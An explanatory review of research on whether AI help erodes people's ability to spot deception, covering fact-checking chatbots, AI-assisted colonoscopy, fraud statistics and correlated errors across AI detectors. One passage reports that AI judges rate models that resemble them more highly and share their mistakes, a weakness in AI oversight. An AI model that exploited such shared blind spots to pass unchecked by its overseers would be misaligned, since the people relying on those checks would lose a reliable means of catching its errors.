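Newer models can also argue for their verdicts. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with a language model persuaded people substantially more than a bare statement of the answer, and the model did not have to be right. In their first experiment, GPT-4.5 argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned, true or false. Even after people had learned that it was wrong four times in a row, 61% accepted its answer to a fifth question, compared with about 40% expected by chance. Persuasion was easier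 because the researchers had picked a question that each person was unsure about.

In the lie-detection experiments, people saw only a verdict or a score on a slider. They were ready to override it, but may be less so after a conversation with a fluent model, particularly since most people start out unsure whether a stranger is lying. They might then make better use of accurate detectors, but they would also be easier to mislead when a detector is wrong.

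## Do people get worse at spotting deception after using AI?

The experiments on lie detection and headlines measured people's judgments while an AI was helping them. Other studies took the AI away and then tested people on something new. People often do worse in the minutes after they lose an AI's help, but there is only weak evidence that they lose skill for longer than that.

### Four weeks with a fact-checking chatbot

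*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers recruited 105 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom for three online sessions, at weeks 0, 2 and 4. Twenty-eight dropped out and ten more failed attention checks, leaving 67.

In each session, people first judged four news items on their own. Each item was a headline with a picture, and two of the four were AI-generated fakes. People then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which searched the web for the headline, examined the picture for signs of AI generation, and had up to nine exchanges to persuade them of the right answer. They judged the items again, then four new ones without help.

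The chatbot was very persuasive. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and people who started with the right one kept it in 99%. Their accuracy without the chatbot did not improve:

| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with before it (same items, average of all sessions) | +21.3 points |
| Alone, before using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (not significant) |
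| Alone, after using the chatbot (new items), week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |

The 15-point decline amounts to about six more wrong answers for every ten people. Nearly all of it came from fake items. In the judgments people made after using the chatbot, accuracy on fakes fell by about 13 points from one session to the next, while accuracy on real news barely changed. People's discernment seems to have fallen as well as their skepticism, because if they had only become more trusting, they would also have accepted more of the real items, and their accuracy on those would have risen. The prevalence effect can't explain the decline, because half of the items people discussed were fake in every session.

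### Tiredness, dependence or lost skill?

People scored 6.8 points lower at the start of the week-4 session, when they had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. A decline after that gap would suggest a lasting loss, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, which includes no change.

The decline was larger in judgments people made just after using the chatbot. Rani and colleagues think at least part of this decline came from tiredness, from making less effort after having an expert to do the work, or from both. They also think people partly recovered between sessions. Tiredness would have affected the end of the first session too, so it explains the decline only if people tired sooner, or cared less, by the third. That is plausible for paid participants repeating a 40-minute task.

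Even the 8.5-point difference between the two declines could easily be due to chance, since the published statistics imply a standard error of about six points. Both results would fit a lasting loss of 11 points that affected people equally before and after using the chatbot, but they would also fit a purely temporary effect. The abstract's claim that AI "may ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities" could be true, but it goes beyond what the study found.

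### No comparison group, and a chatbot that was always right

The study's main weakness is that everyone used the chatbot, so it can't show how much accuracy would have fallen without it. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), people who had already done an image-judging task once, without any training, scored about the same as first-timers. This is indirect evidence that repetition alone doesn't have to lower scores, although a third session may be more tedious than a second.

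The same deepfake study also shows how much scores depend on the choice of items. Among people who had done the task before, those shown one set of images caught 57% of the fakes, and those shown the other caught 70%. That gap is nearly as large as the decline at MIT. Rani and colleagues had only 49 items for the whole experiment, and each person judged only four new ones after each conversation. Their statistical model adjusted for differences between people but not between items, so a harder batch of fakes in week 4 could look like a loss of skill.

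Dropout matters less for the decline, because the researchers compared the same 67 people at each point, but it makes the result harder to generalize. More than a third of the people who started are missing from the analysis, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient or unusually keen on the money.

The researchers also removed the six of their 55 original items that their AI had misclassified. Participants therefore talked to a chatbot that was right about essentially every item, which probably inflated the 21-point gain. If those items had stayed in, the chatbot would have been wrong about 11% of them all and would have talked some people out of correct answers. A chatbot that is never wrong also gives people no reason to check its answers, so the study may have produced more dependence than an ordinary chatbot would. However, people can become just as dependent on a real product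 if they rarely notice its mistakes.

### Did guiding questions help?

Rani and colleagues also looked for signs of dependence by counting keywords in the conversations. People's expressions of agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% in the first session to 28.5% in the last, while signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7%. The method is crude, since "okay" counts as agreement and "maybe" counts as independent thinking. The chatbot was also always right, so agreeing with it more often is not misplaced trust.

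The researchers also sorted participants into five groups by how their comments changed over the month. Fourteen were "dependency developers", who grew more passive, and eight were "growing skeptics", who distanced themselves from the AI. These groups are hard to tell apart, because the paper illustrates both with the same comment, from a participant who admitted to being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories.

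A more promising finding came when the researchers had a language model label each conversation for 21 teaching strategies, such as pointing out flaws in the image or playing devil's advocate. The chatbot's use of guiding questions, such as asking what details the person could verify, correlated positively with how well people later detected fakes on their own (r = 0.29, p = .047). MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, a summary for the public, suggests that systems that guide people's reasoning may be better for learning than systems that hand out answers.

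This correlation is weak evidence for that claim, though the claim may be true. Judging from the published percentages, the correlation rests on 48 data points, only eight of which had no guiding questions. With 21 strategies tested, about one should pass the usual significance threshold by chance, and the paper mentions no correction for this.

The bigger problem is that guiding questions correlated more strongly with accuracy before the conversation (r = 0.46) than after it, and questions can't improve answers people have already given. Some of the pre-conversation correlation could reflect what people learned in previous sessions, but the chatbot may also have asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes, perhaps because it had less to correct.

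### A trial with a comparison group

Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested guiding questions more rigorously in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, a randomized experiment in the United States, India and Singapore that used real photographs with false captions. One group discussed the claims with a chatbot that asked a question at each of five steps and gave its verdict only at the end. The steps were to compare the picture with the caption, compare the caption with the evidence, verify the source, weigh the surrounding evidence, and sum up. A second group read a written fact-check, a third got only links to sources, and a control group got no fact-checks.

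Immediately afterward, people who had used the chatbot judged the claims slightly more accurately than the control group, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. The links and the written fact-check had no significant effect on accuracy, but all three kinds of help made people less willing to share false claims.

About a week later, the researchers retested 2,142 people without help. Relative to the control group, those who had used the chatbot had declined by 0.10 points since the first session, a marginally significant result (p = .09). The groups that had received links or a written fact-check had barely changed.

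Jaidka and colleagues see this as a sign that conversation produces quick but shallow gains, and they suggest that in India it made people slightly worse at judging claims the chatbot had never discussed. In the pooled data, however, the chatbot group started about 0.07 points above the control group and then lost 0.10, which left it roughly 0.03 points below, a difference far too small to distinguish from zero. There is therefore no clear sign that people ended up worse than if they had never used the chatbot.

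The decline in India was larger and highly significant when the researchers measured it from the last false claim in the first session. That comparison also measures change since the first session, so it doesn't show that the Indian users fell below the control group. One American result was in the opposite direction, and the countries did not differ significantly in a formal test.

This trial had the comparison group that the MIT study lacked, and far more participants. But people in the chatbot group used it for only one session, so the trial can't rule out a loss of skill that builds up over weeks of use. It is evidence against the idea that a chatbot can teach lasting skill in one session just by asking good questions.

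### Lasting beliefs without lasting skills

The lack of lasting skill may seem to conflict with a well-known 2024 result. Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people why they believed a particular conspiracy theory, then had a chatbot argue against those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by 22%, according to Rani and colleagues, and the effect lasted. The MIT team based its own chatbot on this design.

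The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Costello and colleagues found a lasting change in what people believed about a theory they had discussed, while Rani and colleagues tested people on news they had never seen. Someone who learns why photographs of the moon landing show no stars can answer that argument from then on, but this won't help her recognize a fabricated picture of a riot. Rani and colleagues did repeat two items from earlier sessions in later ones, but they left these out of their analysis of learning, so their main results don't indicate whether the corrections lasted.

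If the dialogues changed people's minds because people simply deferred to a machine, they might make people more dependent on it. A follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), suggests that people respond to the evidence. According to Rani and colleagues, the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without presenting facts. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dialogues work even when people think the AI is a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) goes further and concludes that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI, not because of it. People can apparently be open to good evidence from a chatbot without learning how to find such evidence themselves.

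### Taking AI away in other tasks

Randomized experiments on other kinds of thinking offer better evidence of a short-term effect. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems or reading-comprehension questions. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the problem and its solution. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and had everyone answer three more questions alone.

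| Experiment | Solved: after AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The rule and an attention check together removed about a quarter of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more weak students remained in the AI group. In the second version, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

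Tiredness can't explain these gaps, because the control group had worked through the same problems without help and was presumably at least as tired. This makes short-term dependence a more plausible explanation for the decline Rani and colleagues saw right after people used the chatbot. The higher rate of skipping in two of the experiments looks more like reduced effort than lost ability. People knew they would earn the same however they answered, so they had little reason to keep trying.

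But the control group also got more practice with fractions, so some of the gap may be skill that AI users never acquired. That part of the gap might not appear in deception detection, where people who practice alone often never find out whether they were right. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so they couldn't measure whether any of the effect lasts until the next day.

How people used the AI may have mattered. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI. The 12% who said they had ignored it solved 89%, well above the control group, which hadn't used it either. That difference must come from the kind of people who chose to ignore the AI, or from chance, and the same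 could be true of some of the gap between hints and answers.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has a similar limitation. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked. The researchers randomized how much the help cost, but people chose whether to pay for it, and those who found the puzzles harder may have been more likely to pay.

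### Doctors who work with and without AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss after AI use comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the video. The task resembles AI-assisted fraud detection in that a detector helps the doctor find something easy to miss, although nobody is trying to deceive the doctor.

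Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI at four Polish centers, before and after the centers introduced such a system. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the decline is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

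This was an observational study, so something other than AI could have caused the decline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the published criticism. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although one would expect both to fall if the doctors had lost skill.

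In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

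In one of the letters the journal published, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practice that part less and pay more attention to the rest, which is harmful only if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the tool fails. Another letter cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI help, as if they were looking for the AI's marks rather than growths. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

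A later study did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across:

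| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well afterward as before, so they had neither learned from the AI nor lost skill. The experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly at any point. Their results make a decline in the odds of detection as large as the Polish estimate (31%) unlikely, but do not rule out a smaller one. Because AI never helped these doctors find more polyps, they may not have come to rely on it.

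The timing of the measurements may explain why the studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when researchers measured their performance without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors no longer have the AI. This would fit the fraction and reading experiments, which found worse performance just after people lost AI help.

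A study from Japan complicates this explanation. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues report that detection without AI did not decline among endoscopists who also alternated between procedures with and without it. Their study was also observational, and it ran for three years, long enough that gains from ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill. None of the three studies randomly assigned some doctors to work with AI and others to work without it over the same period. Doing so would separate the effect of AI from that of experience or workload.

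Even a temporary loss of skill could harm patients, because when an AI system breaks down, doctors have to work without a tool they were using the day before.

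## Is there evidence of erosion across whole populations?

Nobody has shown that whole populations are getting worse at spotting deception, or that they aren't. The studies of skill loss followed groups of people for minutes, weeks or months, and multiplying their results by the number of AI users would not give a population estimate. The closest test on a larger scale, which was of forecasting rather than deception, found no significant AI influence, but it was too small and too early to rule one out. Fraud losses are rising steeply, but possibly for reasons unrelated to skepticism.

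### Why individual effects don't simply add up

In the MIT study, accuracy fell by 15 points among people who had repeatedly checked news with a chatbot. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people in its international survey use chatbots for news each week. A third of those, or about 3% of everyone surveyed, ask about the reliability of a source. If all of them lost 15 points and nobody else changed, average accuracy would fall by half a point. Researchers would need to test about 8,000 people in each round to detect that drop with a 20-item test.

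One person's skepticism can also protect others. If someone reports a phishing email, the provider can block it for everyone, so average skepticism may be the wrong thing to measure. Most people could become careless without much harm, but a small loss of skepticism among the few who report scams could matter a lot. AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026) reports that only 43% of fraud victims in a survey of 1,696 US adults had warned others.

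Deceivers adapt to whatever people learn to notice. Scripps News reported that some malicious users had asked ChatGPT to remove em dashes to hide that AI had written the text. Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data* notes that AI can clean up the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to give scams away. Someone who looks for bad spelling will now catch fewer scams, even though her skill hasn't changed. A test that reuses old emails wouldn't show this drop, and a test with new emails would make it look like a loss of skill.

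Norms about accusing people of lying may shift too. In the weekend-plans experiment, accusations rose by 11 points when everyone saw the classifier's verdict, but each judge made only one decision, about a stranger. If everyone had such a classifier, accusing people might become normal, and honest people might often have to prove themselves. Or accusations might become so common that nobody takes them seriously. These outcomes would push public skepticism in opposite directions, and we can't tell from experiments on isolated individuals which is more likely.

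Finally, some young people may never practice judging claims without AI. The Reuters Institute found that 17% of the youngest age group use chatbots for news each week, compared with 5% of the oldest. Cramer's *AI's impact on cognitive ability* cites a Pew finding that one in five US teenagers get news from chatbots. If this stops them from learning to judge for themselves, skepticism would decline slowly across the population as they replace older people. Researchers would struggle to separate that decline from other differences between generations.

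### How many people rely on AI detectors?

Automatic screening handles far more messages than people submit to chatbots. Google's *How Android Protects You From Scams* (2025) says that Android protects people from over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* explains that this total includes items that Android only warned about as well as those it blocked, so it doesn't show how much deception people never see. A newer feature that listens for signs of fraud during phone calls is off by default and never runs on calls with the user's contacts.

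People also ask chatbots about suspicious messages. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* estimated that around 15 million ChatGPT messages a month worldwide were "scam checks". It also cited a poll in which 36% of US adults, but only 16% of older ones, had used AI to help spot a scam. That 36% is nearly 100 million people. Even if they had sent all 15 million monthly messages, they would average about one each every six months. Some use other chatbots, but most have probably tried this a few times without depending on it.

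More people are using chatbots for news, but the share is still small. The Reuters Institute's figure of 10% is up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 42% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they ever used chatbots to search for information, and 13% said they used them to get news. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports another Pew poll, in which 1% turned first to a chatbot for breaking news.

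Many people who get news from chatbots still have doubts about it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 24% of them found it easy to tell what was true, and about half at least sometimes saw news they thought was inaccurate. According to the Reuters Institute, chatbot users who click through to original sources are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they do so to verify the news. These are self-reports, though, and people may check less often than they say.

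It is hard to measure whether relying on chatbots or spam filters erodes skepticism across a whole population. Few people regularly check news with a chatbot, so any effect on them would barely change the national average. Spam filters are so common that researchers would struggle to find a comparable group of people who don't use one.

### A test on human forecasters

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for AI influence on real forecasts made by a large group of people on Metaculus, a website where users estimate the probability of future events and later find out what happened. Spiro reasoned that AI could damage the group's judgment if AI models make systematic errors, different models make the same errors, and people absorb them.

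To test the first two, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a probability on each of 568 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the pairs. Some models may have seen the answers during training, but the correlation was still 0.78 without the questions where this seemed likely. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

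The correlation is weaker evidence of shared bias than it appears, because both models' errors include the same outcome. Suppose that half of the questions resolve yes and two people answer each one with a random number between 0 and 1. Their answers have nothing in common, but the correlation between their errors is

variance of outcomes / (variance of outcomes + variance of answers) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) ≈ 0.75

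The models were much more accurate than random guessers and may well share biases. All three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of shared biases. Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the human figures come from earlier research. A fairer comparison would use individual people answering the same 568 questions.

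Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022, to test whether people had absorbed the models' errors. For each question, Spiro compared the last group forecast before November 1 with the first one after February 1, 2023. The forecasts had moved toward the AI models' answers (r = 0.20, p = 0.007), but this could have happened because the AI answers were partly right and people were learning more about what would happen. After Spiro controlled for movement toward the true outcome, the remaining movement toward the AI answers was not significant (p = 0.36).

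For every 10 points between the old forecast and the AI's answer, people moved an estimated 0.23 points toward the AI (95% confidence interval: 0.27 points away to 0.73 points toward). If the true effect were equal to this estimate, a study of this size would have about a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would raise that chance to 80%, but the published standard error implies that it would take roughly 1,300.

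The timing is a bigger problem than the sample size. In early February 2023, ChatGPT had been available for only about two months, and GPT-4o and the other models in the study did not exist yet. Forecasters who consulted ChatGPT may therefore have gotten quite different answers than those models gave. This makes the result weak evidence of AI's influence even in early 2023, and almost no evidence of its influence today.

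Spiro's last test compared patterns of error across five topics. The table shows, in percentage points, how much forecasts overestimated the chance of a yes.

| Topic | Questions before / after launch | AI models | People, before launch | People, after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
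| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

The human pattern closely resembled the AI pattern before the launch (r = 0.87) but not afterward (r = −0.28), whereas AI influence would have made the two more alike. Spiro suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data, and that forecasters may since have learned to correct for them. But with only five topics, and as few as six questions in one of them, the change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92).

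The change in resemblance between human and AI forecasts could also come from how Spiro made the comparison. Both correlations use the same AI figures, and about three-quarters of the questions are from before the launch. If unusually few of the earlier technology questions happened to resolve yes, people and AI would both look too optimistic about technology. The later human forecasts concern different questions, so that chance result would not affect them. The resemblance could therefore disappear without any change in how people think.

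### Why forecasters are a poor proxy for the public

Even a much larger study of Metaculus would reveal little about ordinary people. Its forecasters practice, keep public track records and eventually learn whether they were right, while someone who believes a false headline may never find out. The forecasters also had good reason not to defer to these models, because the group's Brier score (a measure of squared error, where lower is better) was 0.084, while the three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. Most people judging a stranger's statement have no such advantage over a detector.

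Metaculus also combines forecasts using a median that gives recent ones more weight. If a minority copied an AI's answer, the median might barely move. But a scammer needs to fool only one person, however skeptical the typical person is. Predicting an election also doesn't require anyone to notice that someone is trying to deceive them.

### Can fraud losses answer the question?

Reported losses to fraud and internet crime are rising quickly in the US. Americans filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and reported losing $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and over $12 billion in 2024, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. Reported losses have risen by nearly 430% since 2020. The FBI recorded almost $20.9 billion in internet crime losses in 2025, up 26%, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26%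 to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). The FTC and FBI totals overlap, so they can't be added together.

Total losses depend on several things besides human judgment:

losses = attempts × share that get past filters × share of those that fool people × average loss

Only the third factor measures how easily people are fooled, and it depends on the quality of the scams as well as on people's skepticism. If attempts rose by 40%, people became 10% harder to fool, and nothing else changed, losses would still rise by 26%, the increase the FBI recorded. Falling losses would be just as hard to interpret, because they might come from better filters.

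People appear to face more attacks. Reports of scammers impersonating the government rose by 40% in 2025, and the FTC attributes the rise partly to fake messages about unpaid road tolls. Some of those reports may be evidence of skepticism, since people can report a scam they recognized and ignored.

Total losses also depend on how much each victim loses. The FTC attributes the upward trend largely to a sharp increase in the number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Investment scams account for about half of reported losses. A few more victims of large investment scams could raise the total considerably even if the public became better at spotting everyday phishing.

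AI may also be making scams more convincing, but official data can't yet show by how much. In its 2025 report, the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time and recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all the losses reported to it (FOX 5 New York, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). The true share could be much higher, because victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI.

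Finally, most victims never report the fraud. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. If that share had risen to 5.5%, the number of reports would have grown by about as much as it did in 2025, even if fraud had not increased. After allowing for underreporting, the FTC estimates that fraud could have cost victims as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, roughly 16 times the reported amount.

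Surveys can reach victims who never filed a report, but their results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Aspen Digital's *2025 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report*, about one in ten Americans had ever lost money to a digital scam or cyberattack, the same as a year earlier. That figure covers people's whole lives, so it would change slowly even if fraud rose quickly. Each year's survey included about 2,000 people, so a change of a percentage point or more could also go unnoticed. AARP's survey puts the share of victims at 38%, but that includes people whose sensitive information was stolen and misused.

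### What nobody has measured

No study has tracked how well the public detects deception without help, which would require using some of the same scams in every round of testing, along with some new ones. Nor has anyone used planted scams to measure a whole population's vigilance, or compared young people who grew up with strong detectors to similar young people who didn't.

Surveys of confidence can't establish whether people have become worse at detecting deception. Many of the 1,252 respondents in U.S. News' *Nearly Half of Americans Receive Scam Messages Every Day* (2026) were confident that they could detect scams, but participants in the phishing experiments were also confident and performed near chance.

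Researchers could get better evidence by studying new detectors as they are gradually released. Google's scam detection for phone calls is available on Pixel phones in only 12 countries, and on Samsung phones it is limited so far to one model line in the United States. Researchers could test phone owners before and after the feature arrives, and compare them with owners in countries still waiting for it. They would need to include everyone who gets access, because people who turn the feature on may already be more worried about scams than those who leave it off.

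## When does one detector's mistake become everyone's mistake?

A population's defenses can fail all at once even if nobody has become less skeptical. Many people may rely on one detector, so that its mistakes affect all of them, or they may rely on different detectors that make the same mistakes. "Algorithmic monoculture" can mean either. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) uses the term for a field in which a single algorithm makes every decision. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) uses it for the tendency of models with shared components, such as training data, to fail on the same inputs. Switching to a rival product helps when everyone relies on one detector, but may do little when different detectors make the same mistakes.

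### One detector with millions of users

On the morning of January 31, 2009, Google's search engine warned people that almost every site might harm their computers. Google kept a list of sites known to install malicious software and put a warning beside any search result that matched it. Someone had added "/" to the list by mistake, and the software treated it as matching every web address. Clicking on a result produced an error message, according to Gaither (2009), in *Google mistakenly warns that search results 'may harm your computer'*.

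These were false alarms. The detector flagged harmful and harmless sites alike, so its warnings didn't distinguish between them until Google's engineers restored the old list. Google said the problem lasted about 40 minutes for any one user, in a statement reprinted in The Next Web's *Google Broke Because of Human Error!?* (2009).

The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike caused a different kind of failure on July 19, 2024, when it sent new detection rules to Falcon, its software that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one rule checked a 21st piece of information about an event, while the software supplied only 20. The software tried to read past the end of its data, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had not exposed the mismatch because the rules they used accepted any value in the 21st place.

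Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of the affected devices ran critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the failure grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and cut people off from healthcare and banking services.

This was an outage, not a false alarm or a miss. The detector took down the computers it was protecting, and users couldn't see phishing emails on computers that wouldn't start. The incident is therefore good evidence that a shared detector can fail everywhere at once, but it provides no evidence about how well people spot deception when their detector stops working.

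Neither incident was a mass miss, where a popular detector lets the same scam through to everyone. Mass misses are the most relevant failure here and probably the hardest to notice. People notice within minutes when a search engine flags every website as unsafe, but a scam that gets past a filter looks like any other email until victims complain. So the famous failures are a poor guide to how common mass misses are.

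### What a second detector adds

Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of deceptive messages. If their misses are independent, both miss the same message 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the time. If their misses are correlated, the share is larger. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses:

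share both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

With two miss rates of 5% and a correlation of 0.6, this is

0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475 = 0.031

or 3.1%, about 12 times the figure for independent detectors.

| Correlation between misses | Share both miss | Missed by both, per 10,000 deceptive messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 0.4 | 2.2% | 215 |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 310 |
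| 1 (identical misses) | 5% | 500 |

If two detectors' misses have a correlation of 0.6, the second catches only 38% of what the first misses, compared with 95% if their misses are independent.

Detectors can end up with the same blind spot because they share training data. Suppose that a new kind of scam makes up one in 1,000 messages, and three companies train detectors on the same 1,000 messages. There is a 37% chance that the set contains no example of the scam, in which case none of the detectors can learn about it from the data. If each company had collected its own 1,000 messages, the chance that all three sets lacked an example would be about 5%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in cases like this, training more models on the same data can't solve the problem. Training more models can help when the mistakes come from chance in the training process instead.

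### How alike are AI models' mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models in a set of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing randomly among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

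Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture were more alike, but accurate models were also more alike, even when they came from different companies. Combining the best detectors may therefore help the least.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a stricter measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will, by chance alone, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The measure subtracts this expected agreement, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and accounts for the probability each model gave to each answer. Among 130 models, each compared only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, similarity rose with accuracy.

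Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%). Shared mistakes are a likely reason. As Kim and colleagues point out, a judge will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

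These results don't translate directly to deception detection. A yes-or-no detector can be wrong about a scam in only one way, so two detectors that both miss it always agree. The more relevant measure is how often both miss the same scam, which a figure like 60% doesn't capture. The models in both studies are also well behind today's best. If the trend has continued, current models are more alike than those were, but we can't confirm that from either study.

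Gorbett and colleagues come closer by having 15 models judge whether statements were true or false. On average, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false statements, and the correlation between their errors was 0.25. Up to 37% of the statements that both models in a pair judged true were false. Some of these shared errors can be detected without an answer key, because a model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them. But if two models both reject the true statement and accept the false one, their agreement can't be distinguished from a correct answer without the key.

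Choosing models from different families barely helped. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity instead of their written answers, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the researchers read the verdicts another way.

This is because these models made so many mistakes that two of them would often have been wrong together even if their errors had been independent. For detectors that miss only 5%, nearly all joint misses come from the correlation. By the formula, cutting the correlation from 0.6 to 0.3 would nearly halve joint misses, from 3.1% to 1.7%. Diversity should therefore matter more among good detectors than it did in this experiment.

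### Nine opinions worth two

For larger groups, there is a formula for how many independent sources would carry as much information as k correlated ones:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

The three AI forecasters that Spiro tested had an average error correlation of 0.77, so together they were worth

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

independent forecasters. The figure measures how little a user gains by averaging their forecasts, not whether the models share biases.

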